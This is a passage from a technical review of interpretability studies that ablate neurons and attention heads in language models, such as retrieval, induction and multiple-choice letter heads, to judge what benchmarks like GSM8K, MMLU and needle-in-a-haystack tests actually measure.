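The researchers conclude that labels such as "math" and "logic" do not fully describe what these benchmarks measure. By their account, GSM8K depends more on stored knowledge and on understanding relationships between things than on quantitative reasoning. This is possible, since word problems require reading and some knowledge of the world.

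But the same scores could mean that the selected weights aren't responsible for the abilities they are named after. Disabling commonsense reasoning tied for the smallest effect on CommonsenseQA among all ten ablations. Disabling long-term knowledge had the largest effect on GSM8K but tied for the smallest on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Arithmetic problems are unlikely to rely on stored facts so much more than science questions do. The close match for BIG-Bench Logical Deduction is the best evidence in the table that the selection sometimes worked.

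Testing each damaged model on new questions from all ten diagnostic sets could help to decide between these readings. It would show whether disabling quantitative reasoning lowers scores on quantitative questions more than on the other nine kinds. The researchers describe two checks on their method, the comparison with attention damage and a review of the questions by people, but neither tests this.

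For the review, ten volunteers, all postgraduate students or early-career researchers, each labelled 50 questions with the ability they thought each question required. They chose the intended label 92.2% of the time, with a range of 74% to 100% across abilities. This shows that the questions look right to human readers, but the model may still answer them without using the intended ability. The diagnostic sets are also multiple-choice benchmarks, written by a language model, and could contain the same sorts of shortcuts as the benchmarks being examined.

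### Negative scores and agreement between models

Some ablations appeared to improve performance on two benchmarks. The lowest scores on LogiQA were −0.010 for long-term knowledge, −0.007 for semantic relationships and −0.003 for quantitative reasoning. WinoGrande, which asks what a pronoun refers to, had scores of −0.002 for both semantic relationships and temporal reasoning. The researchers suggest that abilities a task does not need can mislead a model. In LogiQA, the answer follows from the premises alone, so outside knowledge might lead the model to choose a plausible but invalid option.

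The explanation is reasonable, but the effects are too small to support it. The paper's text gives the gains on LogiQA as 1 to 2 percentage points, which is inconsistent with the scores. With four options, the denominator of the Ability Impact Score can't exceed 0.75, so a score of −0.0098 means a gain of at most 0.7 points. For a model with a baseline of 45%, the gain would be 0.2 points, or about one question in 500. On WinoGrande, which has two options, the gain is less than 0.1 points.

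The researchers also compared the profiles of the three models. They rescaled the ten scores for each benchmark to run from 0 to 1 and computed a similarity for each pair of models:

similarity = 1 − ½ [KL(p, m) + KL(q, m)]

Here p and q are the two profiles, each expressed as shares that add up to 1, m is their average, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. Identical profiles have a similarity of 1. Across benchmarks and pairs of models, the values ranged from 0.53 to 0.89, with a mean of 0.64. All exceeded 0.5, which the researchers took as evidence of broad agreement.

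However, two profiles that rank the abilities in opposite orders can also have a similarity above 0.5. For example, a profile that rises in even steps from 0 for the first ability to 1 for the tenth has a similarity of 0.64 to one that falls from 1 to 0 in the same steps, if the logarithms are to base 2. The published mean is therefore not evidence that the three models depend on the same abilities. A correlation between rankings would have been easier to interpret.

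### Controls and the multiple-choice format

The researchers did not report a control that removed an equal number of random MLP weights, so general damage to the model could account for part of any drop in performance. The ten ablations are partial controls for one another, since each removes the same number of weights.

On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, the ten scores all lie between 0.09 and 0.13. The researchers infer that programming draws on nearly every ability. General damage to the model would give the same result, because a single wrong token can break a program. On HumanEval, another programming benchmark, the scores range from 0.05 for deductive reasoning to 0.33 for semantic relationships. Disabling deductive reasoning did the least harm on HumanEval but nearly the most on BIG-Bench Logical Deduction, so the ablations seem to differ in more than overall severity.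 However, HumanEval has only 164 problems, so a few of them can noticeably change a score.

General damage fits the losses better than the shared question format does. All 20,000 diagnostic questions offer four options, so weights that compare options and select one could rank high for every ability. If disabling such weights caused most of the losses, the losses should have been largest on the multiple-choice benchmarks, but they were smallest there. Averaged over the ten ablations, the published scores are about 0.03 for the six multiple-choice benchmarks and 0.11 for the four with free answers. General damage could produce this difference because free answers leave more room for error, and a small error counts as a complete failure when it breaks an exact match or makes a program fail.

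The format could still have made the ten ablations more alike than the abilities are. Counting the weights that the ten selected sets share would show how serious this is.

### A method from brain imaging

Neuroscientists find the language areas of a person's brain by comparing its responses to sentences and to lists of made-up words, a method called a contrast localiser. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues applied this method to language models in *The LLM Language Network* (2025, first posted in November 2024). Later studies of mathematics and theory of mind build on their method.

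They gave each model 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words, and recorded the output of every layer. A unit in this work is one number in that output. A Llama model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer has 131,072 units. For each unit, they computed a t-value:

t = (mean activation on target texts − mean activation on control texts) / standard error of the difference

A high t-value means a unit is consistently more active on sentences than on non-words. The researchers set the units with the highest values to zero and re-ran three language benchmarks on ten models with up to 13 billion weights. Disabling 0.125% of the units lowered scores substantially, while disabling the same number of randomly chosen units had little effect. With 1% disabled, one model continued "The quick brown fox" by repeating the word "fool".

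Disabling the language units caused clearly larger losses than random damage did, but the losses extended beyond language tests. AlKhamissi and colleagues point out that a model without these units cannot understand its input, so it fails at any task given in words. Disabling them would therefore lower the score on a mathematics benchmark too, but that drop wouldn't show that the benchmark measures language ability.

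AlKhamissi and colleagues then tried two narrower contrasts. For mathematics, they compared hard sums with easy ones. For theory of mind, they compared ten stories about false beliefs with ten about outdated photographs. In a false-belief story, someone might move an object while its owner is away, and the reader has to work out where the owner will look for it. An outdated photograph can also show where an object used to be, but understanding it doesn't require reasoning about anyone's mind.

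The results varied by model. In three of ten models, disabling the mathematics units did the kind of extra harm the researchers expected, with larger losses on harder problems. In four of ten, disabling the theory-of-mind units lowered scores on ToMi, a benchmark of false-belief stories, more than random damage did.

### Mathematics units that lower theory-of-mind scores

Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) followed up these mixed results in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*. They tested eleven language models and five vision-language models (which also accept images), with between 3 and 90 billion weights each. They used the same kinds of contrast, comparing ten false-belief stories against ten photograph stories, and 100 sums with numbers from 100 to 200 against 100 with numbers from 1 to 20.

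In each model they disabled either the 1% of units with the highest t-values, the 1% with the lowest, or a random 1%, and they repeated the random draw 15 times. They then ran three theory-of-mind benchmarks (ToMi, OpenToM and FanToM) and three that require mathematical or visual reasoning (MATH, MathVista and MMStar). The models answered every question with a single letter.

Disabling the units with the highest t-values did not lower scores significantly more than the controls did on any benchmark. On MATH, disabling the units with the lowest t-values lowered scores significantly more than either alternative. On all three theory-of-mind benchmarks, disabling the mathematics units lowered the average score more than disabling the theory-of-mind units did.

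Jamaa and colleagues question whether the contrasts find the right units, and the way they selected the units gives several reasons to agree. If these units were in fact responsible for each ability, the results would imply that the theory-of-mind benchmarks measure mathematics more than theory of mind, which is absurd.

Twenty stories is a very small sample for choosing among more than 100,000 units. With ten stories of each kind, the top 1% of units would have t-values above about 2.5 by chance, even if no unit distinguished the two kinds. Taking the top 1% therefore always selects some units, whether or not the model has any that are specific to theory of mind.

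The arithmetic contrast can miss units used for addition and subtraction. Both the hard and the easy problems require these operations, so units that do the same work in both will have t-values near zero. The contrast favours units that respond to larger numbers, which may have little to do with the algebra and geometry in MATH.

It also makes the result for the units with the lowest t-values less surprising. A strongly negative t-value means that a unit is more active on easy sums than on hard ones, so these units may well take part in arithmetic, although Jamaa and colleagues describe them as the least involved in the task. That makes them a poor control. The random sets are a better control, and the comparison with them still shows no specific effect.

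Disabling the mathematics units may have lowered theory-of-mind scores by damaging the model generally. Setting units in the running sum to zero can disturb many later computations, including the choice of an answer letter. The units selected using the mathematics contrast may also have more influence on the model as a whole. Disabling the theory-of-mind units and re-running the mathematics benchmarks would have helped test this, but the reported comparison covers only the theory-of-mind benchmarks.

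### More stories and a better control

Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues reported a more favourable result in *On Emergent Social World Models* (February 2026). They asked whether models use the same units for theory of mind and for pragmatics, which means understanding what speakers mean in context, as with irony or indirect requests. Their study changed several parts of the earlier design.

They had GPT-5 write 1,400 new texts modelled on materials from brain-imaging experiments, 100 for each condition. Some pairs match very closely. In one, the same story about two people dividing money ends with a question about either what a player believes or how much a player receives. The researchers recorded activations just before the answer, after the model had read the question, whereas Jamaa and colleagues had averaged activations over the whole text.

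They selected only units with a statistically significant difference, and never more than 1% of all units. As a control, they disabled the same number of units with t-values close to zero, which avoids the problem with strongly negative values. They scored models by the probability assigned to each full answer, so the result did not depend on the model producing an answer letter.

The table summarises the results across 20 models and eight versions of the localiser. The estimates come from a regression on accuracy. Positive values mean that the theory-of-mind ablation lowered accuracy, or lowered it more than the comparison did.

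| Comparison | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Theory-of-mind tests: ablated vs intact | 0.25 | 0.14 to 0.35 |
| Theory-of-mind tests: ablated vs control ablation | 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.11 |
| Pragmatics tests: ablated vs intact | 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.39 |
| Pragmatics tests: ablated vs control ablation | 0.07 | 0.02 to 0.12 |
| General language tests: ablated vs intact | 0.13 | −0.10 to 0.35 |
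| Loss on pragmatics vs loss on general language | 0.17 | −0.07 to 0.41 |

The selected units therefore matter only slightly more than the control units. Regressions of this type normally use log-odds. On that scale, ablating the selected units (a fall of 0.25) would lower a model's accuracy from 70% to about 64.5%, and ablating the control units (a fall of 0.19) would lower it to about 65.9%. On theory-of-mind tests, ablating the control units would then cause roughly three quarters as much loss as ablating the selected units.

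Jamaa and colleagues could easily have missed an effect of this size. They compared 11 models on each theory-of-mind benchmark and used 20 stories to choose the units, whereas Tsvilodub and colleagues pooled results from 20 models and about 20 tests per model. The two studies are compatible if contrast localisers find some units with a small extra role in theory of mind and many that matter for other reasons. The better materials probably helped too, but Tsvilodub and colleagues changed too many things at once to show which improvement mattered.

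Neither study shows that the effect is specific to social reasoning. Tsvilodub and colleagues found no clear loss on general language tests, but the interval is so wide that the true loss could be larger than the loss on theory of mind. The direct comparison between pragmatics and general language was also inconclusive. This comparison matters most for a benchmark's validity, because a theory-of-mind benchmark should depend on more than ordinary reading.

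The researchers also tested entity tracking, the ability to follow the state of objects as a text describes changes to them. Disabling the theory-of-mind units harmed entity tracking about as much as it harmed theory of mind and pragmatics. The effect on other tasks, such as analogies, was less consistent. Many theory-of-mind benchmarks include questions about where a character will look for a moved object, and a model has to track objects to answer them. The selected units might track the objects and have no role in representing beliefs.

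The results also varied across the eight versions of the localiser. Only the versions based on false-belief stories and money games found units that did more harm when disabled than the controls did, and the result for one of the two false-belief versions was marginal. The versions based on deceptive and ironic remarks showed no such effect, even on pragmatics tests, where one would most expect it. Tsvilodub and colleagues call this puzzling and describe their overall evidence as suggestive.

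### Choosing neurons by their effect on the answer

Contrast localisers select units that are more active on one kind of text, whether or not this activity affects the answer. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), Han, Andreas and colleagues instead selected neurons by their estimated effect on the answer and found much stronger specificity. They studied six models with 24 to 123 billion weights on 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning.

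Each task consists of pairs of nearly identical prompts with different answers, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16". For every neuron in the MLP layers, the researchers computed:

attribution = (activation on original − activation on alternative) × gradient of the logit difference

The first factor shows whether the neuron responds to the change in the prompt, and the gradient shows whether its activation influences the choice between the two answers. Their product approximates the result of activation patching for all neurons at once. A neuron that only handles the question format has almost the same activation on both prompts, so its attribution is close to zero. The importance score in *Benchmark Profiling* has no similar safeguard against counting such neurons as important.

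Han and colleagues took the top 0.1% of neurons for one task, ran the model on a second task, and replaced those neurons' activations with their values from an alternative prompt for the second task. For example, if the neurons for addition also matter for multiplication, this should push the model towards the wrong product. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and 2.5 points when they came from different domains.

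| Domain of the disabled neurons | Loss on other tasks in the domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Language | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

The difference was statistically significant for every domain except social reasoning, the domain closest to theory of mind. Social reasoning had the weakest result here, as it did with the contrast localisers.

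The small effect of language neurons on reasoning need not contradict AlKhamissi and colleagues' finding that a model without its language units could do nothing, because the two methods pick out different parts of the model. AlKhamissi and colleagues compared sentences with non-words, which finds units involved in almost any part of reading. The language neurons came from comparisons such as "the key is" with "the keys are", which find neurons that distinguish singular from plural. Swapping those neurons' activations leaves the rest of the sentence intact.

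The losses look large partly because Han and colleagues used resample ablation, which supplies wrong information as well as removing the right information. When they instead set the same neurons to zero in one 32-billion-weight model, the loss on other formal tasks fell from 32.9 points to 6.2. The loss on tasks outside the domain was only 0.7 points, so the effect was still specific. Replacing more neurons made it less specific. With the top 5% replaced in the same model, scores fell by 43.0 points on tasks in the same domain and by 16.6 on tasks in other domains.

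Tasks in the same domain might depend on the same neurons simply because they use similar words. To test this, Han and colleagues repeated their analysis of shared neurons on GPT-2, an old model that represents the meanings of words but can't do the reasoning tasks. They found a division between language and everything else, but not among the three kinds of reasoning. When they controlled for the similarity of the prompts, meaning also failed to explain part of the pattern.

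Similar answers are harder to rule out as an explanation. The arithmetic tasks and several of the code tasks all end in a number, so neurons that help produce the right digits would affect all of them, even without doing any calculation. The researchers also kept only problems that the model answered correctly in both versions, most of them short questions with a forced or fully determined answer. These 46 tasks do not show whether the same neurons account for a score on GSM8K, where the model has to read a story, plan several steps and write them out.

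## Ablating attention heads with a known function: long-context and few-shot tests

Han and colleagues chose neurons by their effect on an answer, but that effect does not show what a neuron does. Some attention heads are easier to interpret because their attention weights show which earlier tokens they read from. Researchers have found heads that copy a phrase out of a long document, heads that carry information about a task from the examples in a prompt, and heads that pick out the letter of a multiple-choice answer. If a benchmark depends on one of these operations, disabling the matching heads should lower its score much more than disabling other heads.

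### Finding a sentence in a long document

A needle-in-a-haystack test hides one sentence, the needle, in a long, unrelated text and asks a question that only the needle answers. One popular needle states that the best thing to do in San Francisco is eat a sandwich in Dolores Park. The model is supposed to answer by finding the needle and copying from it.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for the heads that do the copying. By their definition, a head copies a token if the model is writing a token from the needle and the head gives its highest attention weight to that same token inside the needle. They scored each head as follows:

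retrieval score = needle tokens the head copied / all tokens in the needle

A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged the score over about 600 tests per model and called any head above 0.1 a retrieval head. In models from four families, only about 3% to 6% of heads qualified.

They then masked (disabled) these heads and ran new needle tests. With 50 heads masked, about 5% of the total, every model's needle score fell below 50 out of 100. Masking 50 random heads lowered scores much less. When they masked only the strongest retrieval heads, a model's answer might include the sandwich but not the park. With more heads masked, the model gave a made-up answer, such as visiting the Golden Gate Bridge. These answers were still fluent, unlike the repeated sums that a model produced after the much broader attention damage in *Benchmark Profiling*.

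Choosing heads this way avoids part of the circularity described earlier, because the retrieval score depends on where a head attends, not on how much removing it lowers performance. But the heads were identified using needle tests, so lower scores on those tests after the heads are removed are unsurprising and less informative than results on other benchmarks.

Wu and colleagues ran these further tests on a single model, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. In one, they had GPT-4 write questions about recent news articles, which the model could not have seen in training. Masking retrieval heads lowered the F1 score, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, by 9.2% and 23.1% in the two comparisons they report. Masking random heads made no significant difference. Question answering over documents therefore uses these heads, but the model kept most of its score without them. Either other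 heads can also find the passage, or many of the questions require less exact copying than a needle test does.

Wu and colleagues also tested the model on the math benchmark GSM8K, the knowledge benchmark MMLU, and MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts. When the model wrote out its reasoning, masking retrieval heads clearly lowered its scores. The masked model lost track of details in the question and made up others. Masking had almost no effect when the model had to answer without writing out its reasoning. They suggest that the model then relies on knowledge stored in its MLP layers.

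The GSM8K result may have a simpler explanation. A 7-billion-parameter model solves few word problems without writing out steps, so ablation can lower its accuracy only slightly. *Heads That Write, Not Just Point* (2026) describes the same limit in models that search sets of images. As the number of images rises to 50, the intact model's accuracy on yes/no questions approaches chance, leaving little room for ablation to reduce it.

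If the difference is real, solving the same GSM8K problems would depend on copying from the question under one prompt but not under the other, even with the same marking. A statement about what GSM8K measures would have to include the prompt. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) supports the link with written reasoning. It picked heads on one set of long-context problems and disabled them on another, and the Qwen and Gemma models then had trouble producing the next item in their reasoning.

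### Retrieval heads that change from token to token

The 2024 study treats retrieval heads as a fixed list for each model. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar definition to each token separately and found that the list changes from token to token. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 13 heads copied from the needle at an average step, but 238 of the model's 1,024 heads did so at least once. The sets of heads active at consecutive steps had an overlap of only 0.28, where 1 would mean identical sets.

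Lin and colleagues then ran each step twice. In the first run they noted which heads copied the token the model was about to write, and in the second they disabled those heads and let the model choose again. This lowered accuracy far more than disabling the same average number of heads from the fixed list. Other heads took over some of the copying, but accuracy still fell from 1.0 to 0.0 once they had disabled 20 of the active heads. They found the same pattern on HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions that require several facts, using a looser definition of an active head based on how much attention it gives to the relevant facts.

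The comparison is biased toward the changing set. Lin and colleagues picked those needle heads because they were already attending to the right token, whereas some heads on the fixed list were idle at that step, so disabling them could have little effect. Still, the experiment shows that a fixed list misses many heads that sometimes do the copying. A model's benchmark score could therefore depend heavily on retrieval and still fall only a few points when researchers disable the heads on the usual list, so the modest losses on news questions may understate how much those questions depend on retrieval.

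*Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (Bayram, 2026) compared model families. The needle was a random five-character passphrase placed in text from old books, so no model could have memorised it. Only an exact match counted as correct.

| Model | Heads disabled | Intact accuracy | Retrieval heads disabled | Random heads disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 87 of 1,024 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
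| Qwen2.5-7B | 58 of 784 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 1.00 |

The table shows, with a clean random control, that the ablated heads are necessary for the task, and that two models with the same perfect score differ greatly. Bayram calls this a double dissociation, but that would require a second benchmark with the opposite pattern.

Qwen may have kept more than half its accuracy because the search missed some of its retrieval heads. Bayram used a quick method that checks where each head attends just before the answer. A stricter method tracks each head's attention while the model produces the passphrase. The two methods identified largely different sets of retrieval heads, with an overlap of 0.22 for Qwen and 0.47 for OLMo.

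A related experiment shows how much such disagreements can matter. Bayram zeroed only the 16 values in each retrieval head that carry information about long distances in the text, rather than disabling whole heads. As a control, Bayram zeroed the same values in other heads from the same layers. In Mistral-7B, with half of the retrieval heads treated, zeroing these values in heads chosen by the quick method lowered accuracy by about 20 points, while the control lowered it further, to 0.585. With heads chosen by the stricter method, accuracy fell to zero and the control had no effect. Using the quick method alone would have led to the conclusion that retrieval heads in Mistral matter no more than other heads.

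The share of heads treated mattered just as much. In Qwen2.5-14B, treating 30% of the retrieval heads lowered the score by 4.5 points more than zeroing an equal number of other values in the same heads did. The gap was 58.5 points when half the heads were treated and 97.5 when all were. A small drop after a partial ablation is therefore very weak evidence that a benchmark does not require an operation.

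The effect of masking retrieval heads also depends on when they are masked. *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026) reports tests on Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads both text and images. When the researchers masked the heads both while the model read the input and while it answered, accuracy on inputs of 100,000 to 131,000 tokens fell to 0.0% for image needles and 9.1% for text needles. Masking them only during the answer did much less harm, because some of the retrieval happens during reading.

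### What a needle score leaves out

A model can score much lower on other long-context tasks than on needle tests, which counts against the common reading of needle scores as a measure of how well a model handles long documents in general. In *From Interpretability to Performance*, Ma and Okazaki (2026) report scores on HELMET, a collection of seven kinds of long-context task. With inputs of 128,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 95.13 on the needle-like recall tasks, 13.73 on ranking passages by relevance and 3.09 on writing answers with citations.

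Ma and Okazaki tested whether retrieval heads could be used to improve a model. They had the model answer ordinary chat requests twice, once intact and once with its retrieval heads disabled, and trained it to prefer the answers it gave when intact. For comparison, they repeated the procedure, disabling an equal number of other heads instead.

| HELMET task at 128,000 tokens | Before training | Trained against masked retrieval heads | Trained against other masked heads |
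|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 95.13 | 95.44 | 96.69 |
| Citation | 3.09 | 5.25 | 3.45 |
| Re-ranking | 13.73 | 18.16 | 11.38 |
| Summarisation | 27.81 | 33.45 | 34.62 |
| Average of all seven | 46.40 | 48.68 | 47.19 |

The gains on citation and re-ranking are specific to retrieval heads, but the gain on summarisation isn't. Masking other heads also produced about a third of the average gain. In Qwen3-8B the gains were small, and at this length training against randomly chosen heads worked slightly better.

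Training changes the whole model, so the gains may not have come through the retrieval heads. Still, the citation and re-ranking tasks seem to involve the same operation as the needle test, and they leave much more room for improvement. Ablation supports reading the needle test narrowly, as a measure of whether a model can find and copy a phrase, but it doesn't support the broader reading.

### Two kinds of head in few-shot learning

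In a few-shot test, the prompt contains several worked examples, such as words paired with their opposites, followed by a new case for the model to complete. The model has to work out the task from the examples, without further training. Researchers call this in-context learning and have proposed two kinds of attention head to explain it.

An induction head continues repeated patterns. If "Dolores Park" appeared earlier in the text and "Dolores" appears again, the head attends to the earlier "Park" and makes it a more likely next word. To find such heads, researchers feed the model 50 random tokens and then the same 50 again. A head's induction score is the average share of its attention that goes to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token.

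A function-vector head carries a summary of the task. Researchers shuffle the answers in the examples so that the prompt no longer shows what the task is. Then they replace one head's output with its average output on correct prompts for that task:

function-vector score = probability of the right answer with the head's output replaced − probability without the replacement

The score is high if patching in this one head's output makes the model give opposites even though the examples don't demonstrate that task.

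Until 2025, most researchers credited induction heads with few-shot learning. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested this in twelve models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They mean-ablated 1% to 20% of the heads and measured accuracy on 19 language tasks. They computed function-vector scores on different tasks to keep head selection separate from the test.

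Disabling induction heads hurt more than disabling random heads, although less than disabling function-vector heads. This is weaker support for the older view than it first seems, because the two scores are correlated. In seven of the twelve models, no head was in the top 2% for both, but the top function-vector heads typically had higher induction scores than 90% to 95% of all heads. Disabling the top 20% of induction heads therefore also disables many function-vector heads.

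Yin and Steinhardt repeated the experiment, but when disabling induction heads they skipped any in the top 2% by function-vector score, and when disabling function-vector heads they skipped any in the top 2% by induction score. In models with more than a billion weights, disabling the remaining induction heads did about as little harm as disabling random heads, while disabling the remaining function-vector heads still did serious damage. Most of the apparent importance of induction heads had come from heads that score high on both measures. The two kinds mattered about equally only in the smallest model.

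The selection method gives function-vector heads an advantage in this comparison, because their score measures a causal effect on few-shot answers, whereas the induction score measures attention to random tokens. Using separate tasks for selection and testing prevents the heads from being tuned to the test items but does not remove this advantage. The size of the gap is therefore hard to interpret, but the advantage does not explain why disabling strong induction heads had no more effect than disabling random ones.

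The older conclusion had also rested on a different measurement. Instead of few-shot accuracy, an influential 2022 study had used how much better a model predicts text once it has seen more of it:

token-loss difference = loss at the 50th token − loss at the 500th token

Both measures were called in-context learning. When Yin and Steinhardt used the token-loss difference in models with more than 345 million weights, the result reversed, and disabling induction heads did more harm than disabling function-vector heads. The gap narrowed in larger models.

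This is close to a double dissociation, and it shows that two measures with the same name can depend on different computations. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found the same pattern in three more models: an ordinary one, one that had gained layers during training, and one that reused the same layers several times. The last two relied on induction heads more than the ordinary model did, so the balance between the two kinds of head depends partly on the model.

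### What function-vector heads do

Few-shot tasks do not all depend on the same heads. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) describes a model that sees 16 sums whose answers are all one too high and then has to answer another in the same way. It got 86% right. After the researchers disabled six heads, it gave the ordinary sum every time and got none right. Few ablations are specific enough to do this, removing only the extra step that the examples called for while leaving the model able to read the problem and add. None of the six were function-vector heads by the usual definition.

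Ablating two different sets of heads can also lower accuracy by the same amount for different reasons. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) describes translation tasks in which disabling function-vector heads and disabling "concept" heads lowered accuracy equally. Patching revealed a difference that a benchmark score after ablation would not have shown. Copying the outputs of function-vector heads from one prompt to another changed the language of the answer, while copying those of concept heads changed its meaning.

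Disabling a whole set of heads at once can also hide effects. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) reports that some heads that respond to the examples' answers push the model towards the demonstrated task, while others push against it. In its tests on three Pythia models, disabling the two groups changed accuracy in opposite directions. Disabling both together would therefore have a smaller effect than disabling only the heads that help.

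The best evidence of sufficiency comes from a toy task of continuing patterns of the form A-B-A. In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026), researchers added up the outputs of 29 heads from prompts with ten examples and inserted the total into prompts with none. Accuracy in Gemma 2-2B rose from 1% to 86%. With random vectors of the same size, it was 0.5%. The inserted signal was sufficient only when the rest of the mechanism was intact. When the researchers also disabled nine later heads, which turn the rule into a token, accuracy reached only 13%.

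### Visible induction without dependence

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, asked whether a model that shows more induction also relies on it more. They trained small models from scratch with equal amounts of computation, some on natural text alone and others on natural text mixed with short strings of random tokens. Each string was followed by a copy, a reversed copy, or one of the two chosen at random.

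They then disabled the top 2% of induction heads in each layer and measured the change in score on few-shot tasks such as capitalising a word or picking the next item in a list. The table shows the drop as a percentage of the intact model's score. The figure in brackets, calculated from their results, is how much this drop exceeds the drop from disabling the same number of random heads.

| Model size (weights) | Natural text only | With copies | With reversed copies | With both |
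|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | 22.6 (39.6) | 4.9 (12.2) | 5.3 (10.6) | 19.2 (19.2) |
| 0.5 billion | 14.6 (10.4) | 10.3 (14.1) | 8.3 (7.1) | 12.5 (12.5) |
| 1 billion | 19.5 (15.5) | 14.5 (11.9) | 12.9 (13.6) | 8.7 (4.7) |

Sabry and Belz conclude that the copying exercises made induction more visible without making the models depend on it, since the models trained on natural text lost the most from ablation at every size. The evidence fits this conclusion better at the two smaller sizes, where the exercises made induction heads appear in earlier layers and in slightly greater numbers. At the largest size, the model trained on natural text had earlier and stronger induction heads and also depended on them more.

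The random control weakens the result at 0.5 billion weights, where two of the models trained with copies lost more than the natural-text model after subtracting the effect of disabling random heads. At 0.13 billion, disabling random heads in the natural-text model raised its score by 17%, which suggests that the scores are very noisy. Sabry and Belz did not exclude function-vector heads, so some of the losses may come from disabling those.

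The copying exercises did not reliably improve few-shot scores at any model size, and at one billion parameters the model trained on natural text did best on these tasks. A test that only detects whether a model continues repeated strings would therefore be a poor substitute for a few-shot benchmark.

On standard benchmarks such as MMLU and GSM8K, the different kinds of training gave almost the same average score (24.2, against 24.3 for the best alternative, at one billion parameters). Scores this low are weak evidence about whether these benchmarks depend on induction.

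### Choosing a letter

As mentioned earlier, a multiple-choice score depends partly on whether a model can turn its chosen option into the right letter.

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, measured how much the scoring method can matter. They ran MMLU's four-option questions on three sizes of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model, and scored each model in two ways: by the option letter it ranked highest and by the option text it ranked highest.

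| Chinchilla size (weights) | Scored by letter | Scored by text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

The 7-billion model scored barely above chance by letter but 7 points above chance by text. Lieberum and colleagues also gave the models questions that required no knowledge, only the letter of the option that contained a given random token. Only the 70-billion model did better than chance. So the 7-billion model's MMLU score by letter understated its knowledge, and part of the jump from 26% to 68% came from learning to use letters.

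A simple model shows why the two causes are hard to separate. Let k be the share of questions to which a model knows the answer and b the chance that it attaches the right letter to an answer it knows. If it guesses among four options whenever either step fails, then:

accuracy = 0.25 + 0.75 × k × b

On a four-option test where a model otherwise picks at random, a model that retrieves 60% of the answers and matches them to the right letter half the time scores 47.5%, the same as a model that retrieves 30% of the answers and always matches them to the right letter.

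To find how the 70-billion-parameter model selects the correct letter, Lieberum and colleagues patched activations between questions with different correct letters. They traced most of the direct effect on the answer to 32 heads and 13 MLP layers near the end of the computation. These included "correct letter" heads, which attend from the end of the prompt to the correct letter and copy it. An earlier head supplies them with information about which option is correct. The correct letter heads seem to track an option's position in the list, such as third, but position only partly explained their behaviour when the researchers replaced A to D with random letters.

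*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) introduces a test that isolates the step of choosing a letter. A typical item states that corn is yellow, asks what colour corn is, and lists four colours. Every model tested was 100% accurate when it answered in words, but some did much worse when they had to give a letter, and those errors can only come from the format.

They then took the model's internal state at the last token of a prompt where the answer was B and patched it into the same question with the answer at A. In Olmo 7B Instruct, patching layer 24 switched the answer to B, and the effect came mainly from attention. The same layer accounted for most of the effect on both the colour questions and HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. Benchmarks with very different content therefore share a late step, and their scores could correlate across models partly because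 some models handle answer letters badly.

Competent models, though, make few of their errors in choosing the letter. Many of the models that Wiegreffe and colleagues tested scored close to 100% on the colour questions but far lower on MMLU and HellaSwag, so most of their mistakes on those two benchmarks came from the content. How much MMLU measures letter selection therefore depends on the model. Trouble with letter selection can greatly distort comparisons among small or early models, but it affects comparisons much less among models that rarely confuse letters.

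In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) later examined when the model makes its choice. They trained simple classifiers to read the choice from the activations of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B as the models processed colour questions and school science questions. Right after the last option, the classifiers could already identify the chosen option's position in the list. When the researchers reassigned the letters, the classifiers could still identify the position at that point, but they could identify the letter only close to the answer.

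Patching confirmed the late step more clearly than the early one. Replacing the part of the activations that the classifiers used had a large effect just before the answer but almost none right after the last option. The model may compute the early signal but not use it in that form, or the patch may have covered too little of it. Wong and colleagues do not determine whether different attention heads carry out the two steps.

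Disabling the letter heads and scoring a benchmark both by letter and by answer text would help to answer this. If MMLU scores by letter fell to chance while scores by text stayed the same, those heads would handle only the format. The difference between the two scores in the intact model would then be easier to interpret. The text score is not a pure measure of knowledge either, since the largest Chinchilla model did 3 points worse by text than by letter.

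## Arithmetic and reasoning scores: neuron ablation and weight editing

To solve a mathematical word problem, a model has to read the text, plan the steps, do the arithmetic and give the answer in a form the grader accepts. A mathematics score could depend on any of these abilities. Most causal work has started with arithmetic, because researchers can generate thousands of problems and know what a correct method would compute. A later study edited a model's weights and measured the effect on whole benchmarks.

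### Neurons as rules of thumb

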